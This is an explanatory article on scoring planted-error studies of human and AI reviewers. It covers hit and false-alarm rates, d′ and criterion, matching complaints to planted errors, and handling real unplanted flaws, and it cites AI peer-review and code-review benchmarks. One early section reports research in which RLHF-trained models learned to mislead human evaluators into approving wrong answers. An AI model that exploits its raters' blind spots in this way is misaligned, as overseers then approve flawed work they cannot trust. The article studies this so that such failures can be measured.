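# Scoring error-detection studies with planted flaws: hits, false alarms and nitpicks

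## What a planted-error study measures, and why the catch rate is not enough

A planted-error study measures how well a rater finds mistakes. Researchers insert errors into a text, a piece of code or an answer to a question, and record what they inserted and where. They then give the altered item to the rater, who may be a person, an AI system, or a person using one, and compare the rater's judgement with the record. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) is a large example. The researchers put 14 errors into each of three papers and sent them to several hundred reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. AI researchers now use the same method to test automated reviewers and the people who judge what language models write.

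People tend to quote the hit rate from a planted-error study. This is the share of planted errors that the rater found, also called the catch rate or recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. These scores may well rank the systems by ability, but hit rates alone can't show that, because a reviewer who complained about everything would also catch every error. Litvak acknowledges that the study did not measure how often the systems complained about things that were fine.

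### How the experiment works

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact version of the design to test language models that check another model's recommendations. In one of its 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and insists on budget, food and service. The flawed version recommends Chateau West, whose price tier is over the budget. The clean version recommends Le Sel, which meets all three requirements. The request, the four candidate restaurants and the customer reviews are the same in both versions. So if the checking model tends to reject one version and accept the other, the difference in the recommendation is the reason.

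Only clean items show what a rater does when nothing is wrong, but they are easy to leave out because including items with nothing to find looks like wasted effort. For tests of fingerprint examiners and similar experts, *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) recommends equal numbers of the two kinds of item.

A "clean" item has no planted flaws, but it may have flaws of its own, so some apparent false alarms are correct. How many flaws it has depends on what the rater counts as a flaw. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of facts missing from AI-written clinical notes, the share of real notes with something reportable ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the standard for "reportable".

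What the raters know also matters. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers belonged to a study. Some reviewers then found the published originals and either assumed the work must be good or realised that someone had altered their copy and searched harder. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) were more careful in *EduPanel*. They asked experts to check an AI system's scores for teaching videos and warned them that the system could be wrong, but did not mention that anyone had tampered with the scores.

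### Why AI developers care about what raters miss

Much of the current interest comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. Some developers use AI raters instead of people, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both kinds of feedback as common. Training does not penalize a flaw that the raters miss, and it rewards the flaw if it comes with a more persuasive answer.

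Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, watched this happen with small models. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF the evaluators approved more of the outputs, though the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. (Wen and colleagues call this a false positive rate, counting approval as the positive response. In the terms of error detection it is a miss rate, since a wrong answer got through.)

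The errors in that experiment were the models' own. Wen and colleagues could count the misses because both tasks came with answer keys. Most work people would want an AI system to do has no answer key, and planting errors is a way to make one.

Planting an error also helps with a problem that Xing (2026) describes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. When raters split nearly evenly between two outputs, the outputs may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that takes careful thought to see. Raters can miss such a difference because they check easier things, such as fluency, length and confidence. The votes look the same in both cases, so the usual statistical model treats both as a small difference in quality. With a planted error, the researchers know the difference exists, so an even split means that the raters did not see it.

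### The four outcomes

Suppose the rater gives one verdict per item, accept or reject. Four things can happen.

| | Rater rejects the item | Rater accepts the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed item** | Hit | Miss |
| **Clean item** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing here because it means the rater accepted the item, correctly rejecting the idea that something is wrong with it. It comes from experiments on hearing and vision, where it causes less confusion.

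For verdicts, the hit rate (H) is the share of flawed items that the rater rejects, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of clean items that the rater rejects. These two rates contain all the information in the table because, as the teaching page *Signal Detection* points out, the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

The hit rate (H) alone gives little information about how well a rater detects errors. Robson and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells every patient that they have the disease. This doctor detects 100% of cases but has shown no ability to diagnose. Few real raters are that extreme, but any rater can raise their hit rate by flagging errors more readily.

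### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating a rater's ability to detect errors from their readiness to object. It dates from the 1950s, and Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls a 1966 book by Green and Swets the classic text.

The theory assumes that each item gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that this amount can be expressed as a single number. Flawed items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies. Some clean items look suspicious because of an odd phrase, and some flawed items read well. On a plot of how often each amount of evidence occurs, the clean items form a bell curve (a Gaussian, or normal, distribution) and the flawed items form another further to the right. Raters make mistakes because the two curves overlap. The equal-variance version of the model assumes that the curves are equally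 wide.

The rater picks a cutoff on this scale and objects whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve to the right of the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve to the right of it. Moving the cutoff left raises both rates and moving it right lowers both, so no choice of cutoff can raise hits and reduce false alarms at the same time. Doing both requires the curves to overlap less, which means the rater has to get better at telling flawed items from clean ones.

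Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the rater's cutoff, in the same units. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets include it (NORMSINV in Excel).

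Both formulas follow from the picture. If the clean peak is at 0, the flawed peak at d′ and the cutoff at k, then F is the share of the clean curve above k, so k = −z(F). The flawed peak is d′ − k above the cutoff, so z(H) = d′ − k. Substituting −z(F) for k gives the first formula. The cutoff's position c is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, d′/2, so c = k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′ gives the second formula.

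A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell flawed items from clean ones. A c of 0 means the rater favors neither objecting nor accepting, a positive c means the rater wants strong evidence before objecting, and a negative c means the rater objects readily. Some papers leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, so it is worth checking the convention before comparing values across papers.

The model assumes that the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. This can be wrong, and one pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test it. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also has no finite z value. Researchers have proposed other indices partly because of these problems.

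### Two raters

Rater A rejects 60% of the flawed items and 10% of the clean ones. Rater B rejects 80% of the flawed items and 40% of the clean ones.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Rater B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | −0.29 |

A tells flawed items from clean ones better than B does. B catches more errors because B objects more readily, so the catch rate alone would make B look like the better rater. The model predicts that A would catch 90% of the flawed items if A rejected 40% of the clean ones, as B does. B would catch only about 43% of the flawed items at A's 10% rejection rate for clean ones.

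The EduPanel study provides real rates to compare with these. The experts saw the AI system's score and its reasons, then rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Dong and colleagues had replaced some scores with wrong ones, at least two points off, and kept 26 of these for the analysis after screening. For clean items, they used 80 unaltered scores close to the reference. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the clean scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The figures are rough because pooling twelve people into one pair of rates hides the differences between them. The experts' d′ is almost the same as rater B's, even though B's catch rate is nearly twice theirs.

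An employer who can't change the raters' instructions should still prefer B if flawed and clean items are equally common and a miss does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a false alarm annoys a passenger but a miss can lead to a hijacking. But an employer who can change the instructions should hire A and ask A to object more readily.

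The proportion of flawed items also matters. Among 1,000 items of which 50 are flawed, A would catch 30 and wrongly reject 95, while B would catch 40 and wrongly reject 380. These figures assume that the raters behave as they did in the experiment, which is doubtful because radiologists and baggage screeners shift their criterion when targets become rare, a problem that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the prevalence effect. A study in which half the items are flawed is convenient for estimating d′, but it may give a poor estimate of the c that the same raters would use at work.

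### When there are no clean items

The *BMJ* trial compared reviewers who attended a one-day training workshop, reviewers who received a self-taught package, and a control group with no training. On the first paper after the training, reviewers in the control group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, compared with 3.14 in the self-taught group and 2.96 in the workshop group. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, at 92% in the self-taught group and 84% in the workshop group, compared with 76% in the control group.

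The training may have made the reviewers better at detecting flaws, or it may have taught them that a good reviewer is a harsh one. The trial's data fit both explanations, because every paper was badly damaged, so rejection was always the right answer, and nobody knows how often these reviewers would have rejected a sound paper. If the control group and the self-taught group would both have rejected 30% of sound papers, then d′ was 1.23 for the controls and 1.93 for the self-taught group, a large improvement. If the self-taught group would instead have rejected 57% of sound papers, and the controls still 30%, then d′ was 1.23 for both groups and the whole effect on the verdicts was a change of criterion.

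The number of errors found cannot show whether training made reviewers more skilled or only more inclined to object, because reviewers who raise more objections of every kind will also name more of the planted errors, and the trial's outcome measures did not include mistaken objections. About six months later, the trained groups' advantage in finding errors was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, while the self-taught group still recommended rejection more often than the controls (91% against 74%). This is weak evidence, but it slightly favours a lasting change in readiness to reject over a lasting gain in skill.

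### Verdicts and lists of complaints

The formulas for d′ and c require a verdict on each item, but many reviewers, human and automated, produce an open-ended list of complaints instead. Every system in Litvak's study did this, and the top scorer returned 512 comments on ten papers.

When a rater gives a verdict on each item, every clean item is exactly one opportunity for a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate F has a denominator. A reviewer who lists flaws instead has no fixed number of opportunities. In a thirty-page paper, we could count one for each sentence, for each pair of sentences that might contradict each other, or for each thing the paper could have mentioned and did not. Any choice is arbitrary, so we cannot count correct rejections, and without them we cannot calculate F, d′ or c.

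Other fields have the same problem. In digital forensics, *Leveraging reinforcement learning for an efficient windows registry analysis* sets correct rejections aside as uninformative because nobody has an exhaustive list of the irrelevant evidence. In radiology, where a reader may mark any number of spots on a scan, *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* plots the average number of false marks per case on an axis with no upper limit. Radiologists have scoring methods designed for such data.

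For a list, researchers can still compute precision, the share of complaints that are correct, though someone has to check the complaints. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test of an AI checker for scientific papers that measured hit rate and precision separately. For the hit rate, the researchers injected 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the checker flagged. For precision, they drew 60 published papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, and checked whether each complaint was real. This is much better than a catch rate alone. But the two figures come from different papers with different kinds of error, and the precision figure leaves out every paper in which the checker had flagged nothing substantive. They do not combine into a measure of sensitivity the way H and F do.

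Litvak's only measure was how many planted errors each system caught. The top system made 512 comments, which covered 71 planted errors. The other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, raise trivial points or be wrong. Litvak notes that the more successful systems raised more issues in general, which could be because they were better reviewers or because they had a lower bar for raising an issue.

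A rater who gives a verdict rather than a list of complaints can reject a flawed item for a bad reason and still score a hit. To address this, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation broke. A study can also ask each rater for a list of complaints and then a verdict, as the *BMJ* did. The list shows whether a rater who rejected a flawed item had found the error, and the verdicts give a false-alarm rate if some of the items are clean.

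## Deciding whether a complaint matches a planted error

Someone has to compare a reviewer's complaints with the record of planted errors and decide which errors the reviewer found. The hit rate depends on the matching rule they use. A strict rule can make a good reviewer look poor, and a loose rule gives credit for complaints that are close to the error but don't identify it.

It can be hard to decide whether a complaint matches the planted error. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant task, the planted error is recommending a restaurant over the user's budget. A complaint that the restaurant costs too much is clearly a hit. A complaint about its service concerns the right restaurant but a different fault. A complaint that the recommendation ignores what the user asked for is true, but it would also apply to many other mistakes.

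### Human graders, locations and AI judges

The most direct method is to have a person compare the complaint with the record of the planted error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), graders read a description of each inserted bug and rated from 1 to 7 whether a critique included it. This gets expensive with thousands of errors and many reviewers, so many recent studies automate some or all of the matching.

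A program can easily compare locations. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models as code reviewers, a complaint matches if it names the right file, comes within five lines of the recorded error and has a compatible type (a "bug" can match a "logic" error). These checks settled about 70% of cases, and an AI judge ruled on the unclear ones, such as complaints with the right file but the wrong line. Location is weak evidence of what the reviewer meant, though. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song also gave points for shared keywords, but a matching line number alone was enough for a hit.

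An AI judge can read the complaint and the record of the planted error and answer whether they describe the same problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared several automatic measures with human decisions about which code-review comments had found a known defect. AI judges came closest to the human decisions. The best one reached an agreement of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, let three judges from different companies vote, which removes mistakes that only one judge makes but not mistakes that the judges share.

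### FLAWS: matching the passage

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could point to the passage that contains an error. They started with papers accepted at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference. A language model listed each paper's main claims and then rewrote one or more passages to undermine a claim. A fresh copy of the same model, told that someone had tried to break a claim, searched the altered paper, and the researchers discarded every error it found. This left 713 altered papers with one error each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the errors and GPT 5 wrote 265.

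Five models then read the altered papers and returned up to ten excerpts from each, with the most serious error first. No excerpt could be longer than the longest passage on record for that error. Without these limits, a model could submit the whole paper and be sure of a match.

An excerpt counts as a hit if it passes either of two tests. The first uses edit distance, the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other. Dividing this by the length of the longer passage and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, and any score above 0.5 is a match. For example, turning "algorithm A is better than B" into "algorithm B is better than A" takes two replacements in six words, so the similarity is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. These sentences match despite making opposite claims, which is fine because the test checks only location. The program also tries runs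 of consecutive sentences within each passage, so an excerpt that covers only part of the passage can match.

The second test uses an AI judge, which can recognise the same passage in a different format. Xi and colleagues instructed it not to assess whether the alleged error was real. Both tests therefore check only whether the reported error is in the right place. The models had to explain the errors they reported, but the explanations did not affect the score.

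GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with its full list and 9.0% with its first excerpt alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 19.8%. Part of this gap comes from list length, since GPT 5 typically submitted nine excerpts and Gemini four. If only the first three excerpts count, GPT 5 scores 19.2% and Gemini 15.7%. All the scores are low partly because the filtering removed an error whenever the model that wrote it could find it again.

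### Matching the reason as well

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, also required reviewers to give the right reason. The researchers planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The errors were altered symbols and numbers, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments. Every comment in a review had to quote a passage and explain the problem. A program first checked whether the quotation covered at least 75% of the altered text, or the reverse. An AI judge then rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation identified the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a hit.

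The 75% cutoff made little difference to the number of hits. Nguyen and colleagues varied it in a test on 58 planted errors, of which the reviewers had found 25 under the usual rule. Lowering the cutoff to 50% gave the judge 377 pairs of comments and errors to rate instead of 138, but added only two hits. A roughly matching quotation is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer saw the error. The test does not show whether the judge's ratings were right.

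On a subset of 24 papers, the best system, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. It caught 85.2% of the experimental errors but only 47.3% of the altered symbols and numbers. Pooling its comments across six underlying models raised the total to 83.3%, though the pool also contained all the complaints from six reviews. These rates are much higher than those in FLAWS despite the stricter rule, but they are a poor basis for comparing the reviewers, because Xi and colleagues tested older models, allowed only ten excerpts and kept only errors that a model had already missed.

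A **right-reason hit** requires the rater to name the planted error. Verdicts need the same check, since a rater can reject a flawed item for a bad reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often this happens. Twelve language models judged hardware designs written in Verilog and gave a short reason for each verdict. The set included 114 designs with a known bug, and the models correctly rejected these 1,309 times in total. Two AI judges labelled each reason as grounded (it names the real defect), spurious (it alleges a defect that doesn't exist) or vague. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every reason labelled spurious.

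Overall, 94% of the reasons were grounded, but one very weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy designs and gave the right reason for only 41%. Stronger models also sometimes got credit by luck. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a design with a faulty reset, but they objected to a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset. So for most of these models, counting rejections is a fair substitute for checking the reasons, but for a weak reviewer it can nearly double the hit rate.

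The judges' reliability is harder to assess. They agreed on 93% of the reasons, but nearly all were grounded, so two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 85%. Each judge also favoured explanations from its own company's models, by up to nine percentage points in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Researchers need to set a rule for vague complaints in advance. Mahmud's judges accepted a partial description of the bug but rejected generic phrases such as "incorrect logic". *Bigger Isn't Always Better* gives half a hit for a partial match, which makes borderline decisions affect the score less but lets a reviewer build up a score from half-right complaints. A stricter test is whether someone who read only the complaint would know what to fix. "The restaurant is too expensive" passes this test, and "this ignores the user's needs" fails.

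### Omissions and errors with several locations

An omission leaves no text to quote. Suppose a proof should cover all numbers, but someone has deleted the case for zero and negative numbers. One reviewer might quote the remaining case, another the theorem and a third the conclusion, and all three could be describing the same gap. A location rule would accept only the comments that quote text near the recorded location. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors of this kind, and their overlap check could have thrown out a correct comment before the judge read it. Lowering the cutoff would not help if the reviewer quoted an entirely different passage. For omissions it is safer to match on the description of the error, or to list several acceptable locations beforehand.

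Other errors make several passages wrong. If someone changes the stated goal of an algorithm, an unedited claim about its running time many pages later may become false. For each planted error, Xi and colleagues had a model list all the passages that the change had made wrong, and they counted a complaint about any of them as a match. This is fair to a reviewer who notices the contradiction but points to a passage that wasn't edited. It also makes accidental hits more likely for errors that affect many passages.

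### Counting each error once

A reviewer who makes five complaints about the same error has found one error. If all five counted, reviewers could raise their scores by repeating themselves, and the number of hits could exceed the number of planted errors. It also makes sense to let each complaint count for only one error. Otherwise a vague complaint like "the statistics are unreliable" might earn credit for every statistical error in a paper.

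Applying both restrictions gives one-to-one matching. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses it to compare an AI reviewer's comments with those of human reviewers, and the same method works for planted errors. The order of assignment can change the score. Suppose complaint 1 fits errors A and B, while complaint 2 fits only A. A program that works down the list might assign complaint 1 to A, which leaves complaint 2 unmatched and B unfound. Assigning complaint 1 to B and complaint 2 to A gives two hits. A scorer should therefore compare all possible assignments and choose the best one.

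One-to-one matching is unfair to a reviewer who correctly describes two errors in one comment. Splitting such comments into separate claims before matching solves this.

### How matcher error distorts the hit rate

Any matching rule will make some mistakes. Let H be the true hit rate, a the chance that the matcher recognises a true match, and b the chance that it credits the reviewer with an error they did not find. The reviewer found a share H of the planted errors, and the matcher recognises a fraction a of those. The reviewer missed a share 1 − H, and the matcher wrongly credits a fraction b of those. Adding the two gives

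observed H = aH + b(1 − H)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an equivalent formula for AI judges in general. They recommend having people label a sample of cases to estimate the two error rates, and then solving for the true rate:

H = (observed H − b) / (a − b)

In a pilot by Xi and colleagues, a person checked 190 lists of excerpts and decided that 42 of them identified the planted error. The automatic rules compared with these decisions as follows.

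| Matching rule | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance only | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| AI judge only | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The combined rule recognised 38 of the 42 true finds and wrongly credited 18 of the 148 misses. The true hit rate was 42/190, or 22%, but the observed rate was 56/190, or 29%. The formula gives the same result: 0.90 × 0.22 + 0.12 × 0.78 = 0.29. The rule overstated the hit rate because misses far outnumbered true finds, so it wrongly credited more misses (18) than it overlooked finds (4).

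When the true hit rate is high, matcher error lowers the score instead of raising it. With the same a and b, a reviewer who finds 20% of the errors would score about 28%, and one who finds 80% would score about 74%. Matcher error therefore makes reviewers look more alike than they are, in this case shrinking a 60-point gap to about 47 points.

In a later check on the finished benchmark, the combined rule did much better, with a at about 0.98 and b at about 0.03. That check used the 253 cases on which two human annotators agreed and left out 32 on which they disagreed, which were probably harder to match. Correcting GPT 5's reported hit rate of 39.1% gives about 38% with these values and 34% with the pilot values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 19.8% becomes 17% with these values and 10% with the pilot values. GPT 5 stays ahead either way, but Gemini's true hit rate could be half of what the benchmark reports.

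*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is barely better than chance, because the formula then divides by a small number. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. Reusing the same a and b for several reviewers also assumes that the matcher makes mistakes equally often on each reviewer's complaints.

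This assumption is doubtful for lists of complaints, because each complaint adds a chance of a false match. Suppose each complaint has a 1% chance of being falsely matched to a given error, independently of the others. Then b is about 4% for a reviewer who makes four complaints and about 40% for one who makes fifty. Researchers should therefore estimate a and b separately for each reviewer, or at least compare reviewers who make similar numbers of complaints.

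### When the planted error is not an error

Even a perfect matcher gives a misleading hit rate if the record of planted errors is wrong. One member of Nguyen's team examined 40 planted errors that had passed the automatic checks and judged 33 (82.5%) valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. Some edits to numbers had produced nonsense, such as a quantity with two powers of ten in a row. Some altered claims did not clearly contradict anything else in the paper, so a reader would have had no firm basis for calling them false.

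If 17.5% of the whole benchmark is doubtful, the best system, which scored 71.6%, could have found anywhere from 66% of the valid errors (if it also found all of the doubtful ones) to 87% (if it found none of them). The 82.5% comes from a sample of only 40, so it could easily be off by ten points. The same check on FLAWS covered 59 errors from each of the two models that wrote them, and the annotators accepted 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's.

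## Real flaws that nobody planted

A complaint that matches no planted error may still be correct, because real texts have flaws of their own. In a published machine learning paper, these can be about as numerous as the planted ones. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. A hand check of a sample suggests that about five in six of these complaints are right, which would mean nearly four real mistakes per paper, plus any the checker missed. By comparison, each test copy in the study had six planted errors.

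Some of these unplanted flaws are small. One paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others are serious, such as a mistake in probability theory that invalidates three of a paper's four main theoretical results. A reviewer who reports either flaw is doing the job well, but neither would be on the list of planted errors.

### Four rules for unmatched complaints

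Researchers can count all unmatched complaints as false or ignore them. They can also adjudicate, which means asking experts or a panel of AI judges whether each complaint is right. Another option is to give the reviewer the unaltered original, called the clean twin, as well. Flaws that were already there appear in both versions, so a complaint about one of them should turn up in both reviews.

Suppose a researcher plants eight errors in a paper and a reviewer makes 20 complaints. Five match planted errors, nine describe real flaws that nobody planted, and six are spurious. The hit rate is 5/8, or 63%, however the researcher scores the nine unplanted flaws, but the precision depends on that choice.

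| Rule | Treatment of the 15 unmatched complaints | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | All 15 count against the reviewer | 5/20 = 25% |
| Ignore | All 15 drop out | Not measured |
| Adjudicate | Nine count as correct and six as spurious | 14/20 = 70% |
| Clean twin | All 15 should reappear in the review of the original | Not measured until someone adjudicates them |

Counting unmatched complaints as false can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second reviewer makes eight complaints, of which four match planted errors and four are spurious. This reviewer's precision is 50% with or without adjudication. That is twice the first reviewer's precision under the count-as-false rule, but clearly below it after adjudication.

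Precision also depends on how many errors the researcher planted. With 16 planted errors instead of eight, the first reviewer might find ten and make the same 15 other complaints. Precision under the count-as-false rule would rise from 25% to 40%, and adjudicated precision from 70% to 76%, though the reviewer is no better. Precision measured on unaltered texts is a better guide to how often a reviewer's complaints are right in ordinary use.

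### Counting them as false

Song used the count-as-false rule in a study of whether AI-written work benefits from review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then inserted one error of each of five types into every item, ranging from factual errors to missing functionality. Claude reviewed the items in four different setups, and three models from Google and OpenAI reviewed them with and without the original request. Across these ten conditions, the average hit rate ranged from 20% to 40% and the average precision from 21% to 35%.

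Song states that a complaint counted as a false positive even if it identified a defect that was there before the planting. The precision figures are therefore closer to a lower limit than to an estimate. The Google and OpenAI models made 1,995 unmatched complaints in 526 sessions, nearly four per session. A keyword search attributed 187 of these to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, mostly claims that some feature or tool did not exist. Nobody checked by hand how many of the rest were real defects. The reviewers rated 55% of their unmatched complaints as major or critical, compared with 70% of the matched ones. The 55% could be because many of the unmatched complaints were real or because the reviewers were overconfident.

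Song's main result doesn't depend on the rule, because it only compares hit rates. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The comparisons of single reviewers are less secure because they use F1, which combines precision and hit rate. On code, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude in a fresh session, but Claude had the higher F1 (40.7% against 37.2%) because its precision was higher (46.9% against 35.6%). However, Claude had written the code, and if GPT-5.4 was better at noticing the bugs Claude had left in by accident, the rule would have lowered GPT-5.4's precision for reporting them.

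The rule is fair if the record of flaws is complete, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, planted rule violations in the activity records of AI agents and asked language models to audit them. In some trading records, Xue changed the agent's intended trade so that it no longer matched the approved one. This also broke a second rule requiring a note to explain any such difference, but the answer key listed only one violation. Models that reported the missing note lost points for a correct finding.

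For a new set of tasks, Xue used separately written programs to check every record against the rules, and kept only the records whose violations exactly matched the answer key. Any reported violation that wasn't in the key could then safely count as false, at least as far as those rules go. One auditor, DeepSeek-v4-pro, reported violations in 98 of the 100 records that had none. Checking by program works for records with four explicit rules, but nobody can write a program that lists every flaw in a research paper.

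### Ignoring them

Nguyen and colleagues and Litvak scored only the planted errors, which avoids penalising correct complaints but leaves spurious ones unmeasured. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, shows how much this can hide. In a test with 68 planted errors, all of them invented citations or broken cross-references, the tool found 67 and raised no false positives. But on 27 real papers it produced 1,755 findings. An AI judge examined up to 20 of the top findings for each paper, 379 in total, and called 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. If the judge was right, precision on these was between 14% and 40%. Most of the false findings came from the part of the tool that looked up references in databases, which the planted errors had not tested.

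### Asking people to adjudicate

The checker in *To Err Is Human* uses GPT-5 twice, once to find mistakes and once to remove false positives. It looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, which are easier to judge than complaints about novelty or style. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in the 60 published papers in the precision test. The researchers checked them all and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

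The hit-rate test used 15 altered papers, three copies each of five papers that team members had co-authored. The researchers ran the checker three times on every copy and read its reports by hand. On average, it found 60.0% of the planted errors, with rates from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical mistakes. This part of the study ignored everything else the checker flagged.

If the researchers had counted those other complaints as false, the same checker would have looked much worse. At a hit rate of 60%, it finds on average 3.6 of the six planted errors in a copy. If it also made its usual 4.66 complaints about the paper's own content, counting those as false would give it a precision of about 44%.

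The adjudication also showed why some complaints were wrong. One paper used the letter Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it clearly, but the checker objected, probably because Z usually means something else. In another case, converting the paper to text had removed a square root sign, so the formula the checker saw was wrong. The conversion also led the checker to misread an algorithm that used indentation to show which "if" an "else" belonged to. So some of the spurious complaints, which made up 17% of the total, came from the file conversion rather than the model's reasoning.

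The researchers who built the checker also judged its complaints, and they knew that every complaint came from it, so they may have given it the benefit of the doubt. They also report disagreeing about which mistakes were substantive, though that is a separate question from whether the complaints were true.

### Using the unaltered original

Comparing a flawed file with its clean twin shows exactly what the researchers changed, and therefore where the defect is, whatever the reviewers say about it. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) planted defects in eight code files and kept clean versions of seven. He had scored the reviews by searching for keywords, some of which he had chosen after seeing reviews. When he derived new keywords from the differences between the files, all 72 verdicts stayed the same.

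Having the reviewer read both the original and the altered version can also help match complaints to planted errors. A complaint that appears in both reviews can't be about the planted error, while one that appears only in the review of the altered version is probably about that error or something it made wrong elsewhere.

However, AI reviewers rarely produce the same list twice. Two of Kwon's configurations gave the models identical prompts for the first round of review, yet one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. In Song's study, two fresh sessions of Claude on the same item shared only about half of their finds. A complaint can therefore be missing from one review by chance. Running the reviewer several times on each version helps. If a complaint turns up in eight of ten reviews of the altered version and one of ten reviews of the original, the planted error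 probably caused it. If the counts are five and four, the complaint is probably about something already in the original.

The comparison also can't show whether a complaint about the original is right. A reviewer who misreads the same equation in both versions will make the same mistaken complaint twice. Someone still has to judge whether the complaint is right, but they can do so using the original alone.

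Zubeldia and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as contradictions between sections, and were subtle, clear or blatant. Each paper had three altered copies, usually with four errors each, and one clean copy. The researchers used the altered copies to measure the hit rate. For the clean copies, GPT-4.1 extracted the definite complaints from each review, leaving out tentative or debatable ones, and judges or software then marked each complaint as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

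The study tested twelve review systems, including the researchers' own, Skepthical, which combines several models with software that checks calculations and retrieves cited papers. Others were single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a prompt of almost 6,000 words. The table gives the share of planted errors each system found and the share of its complaints on clean copies that were judged false in adjudication.

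| Reviewer | Hit rate, astrophysics | Hit rate, machine learning | False share, astrophysics | False share, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
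| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

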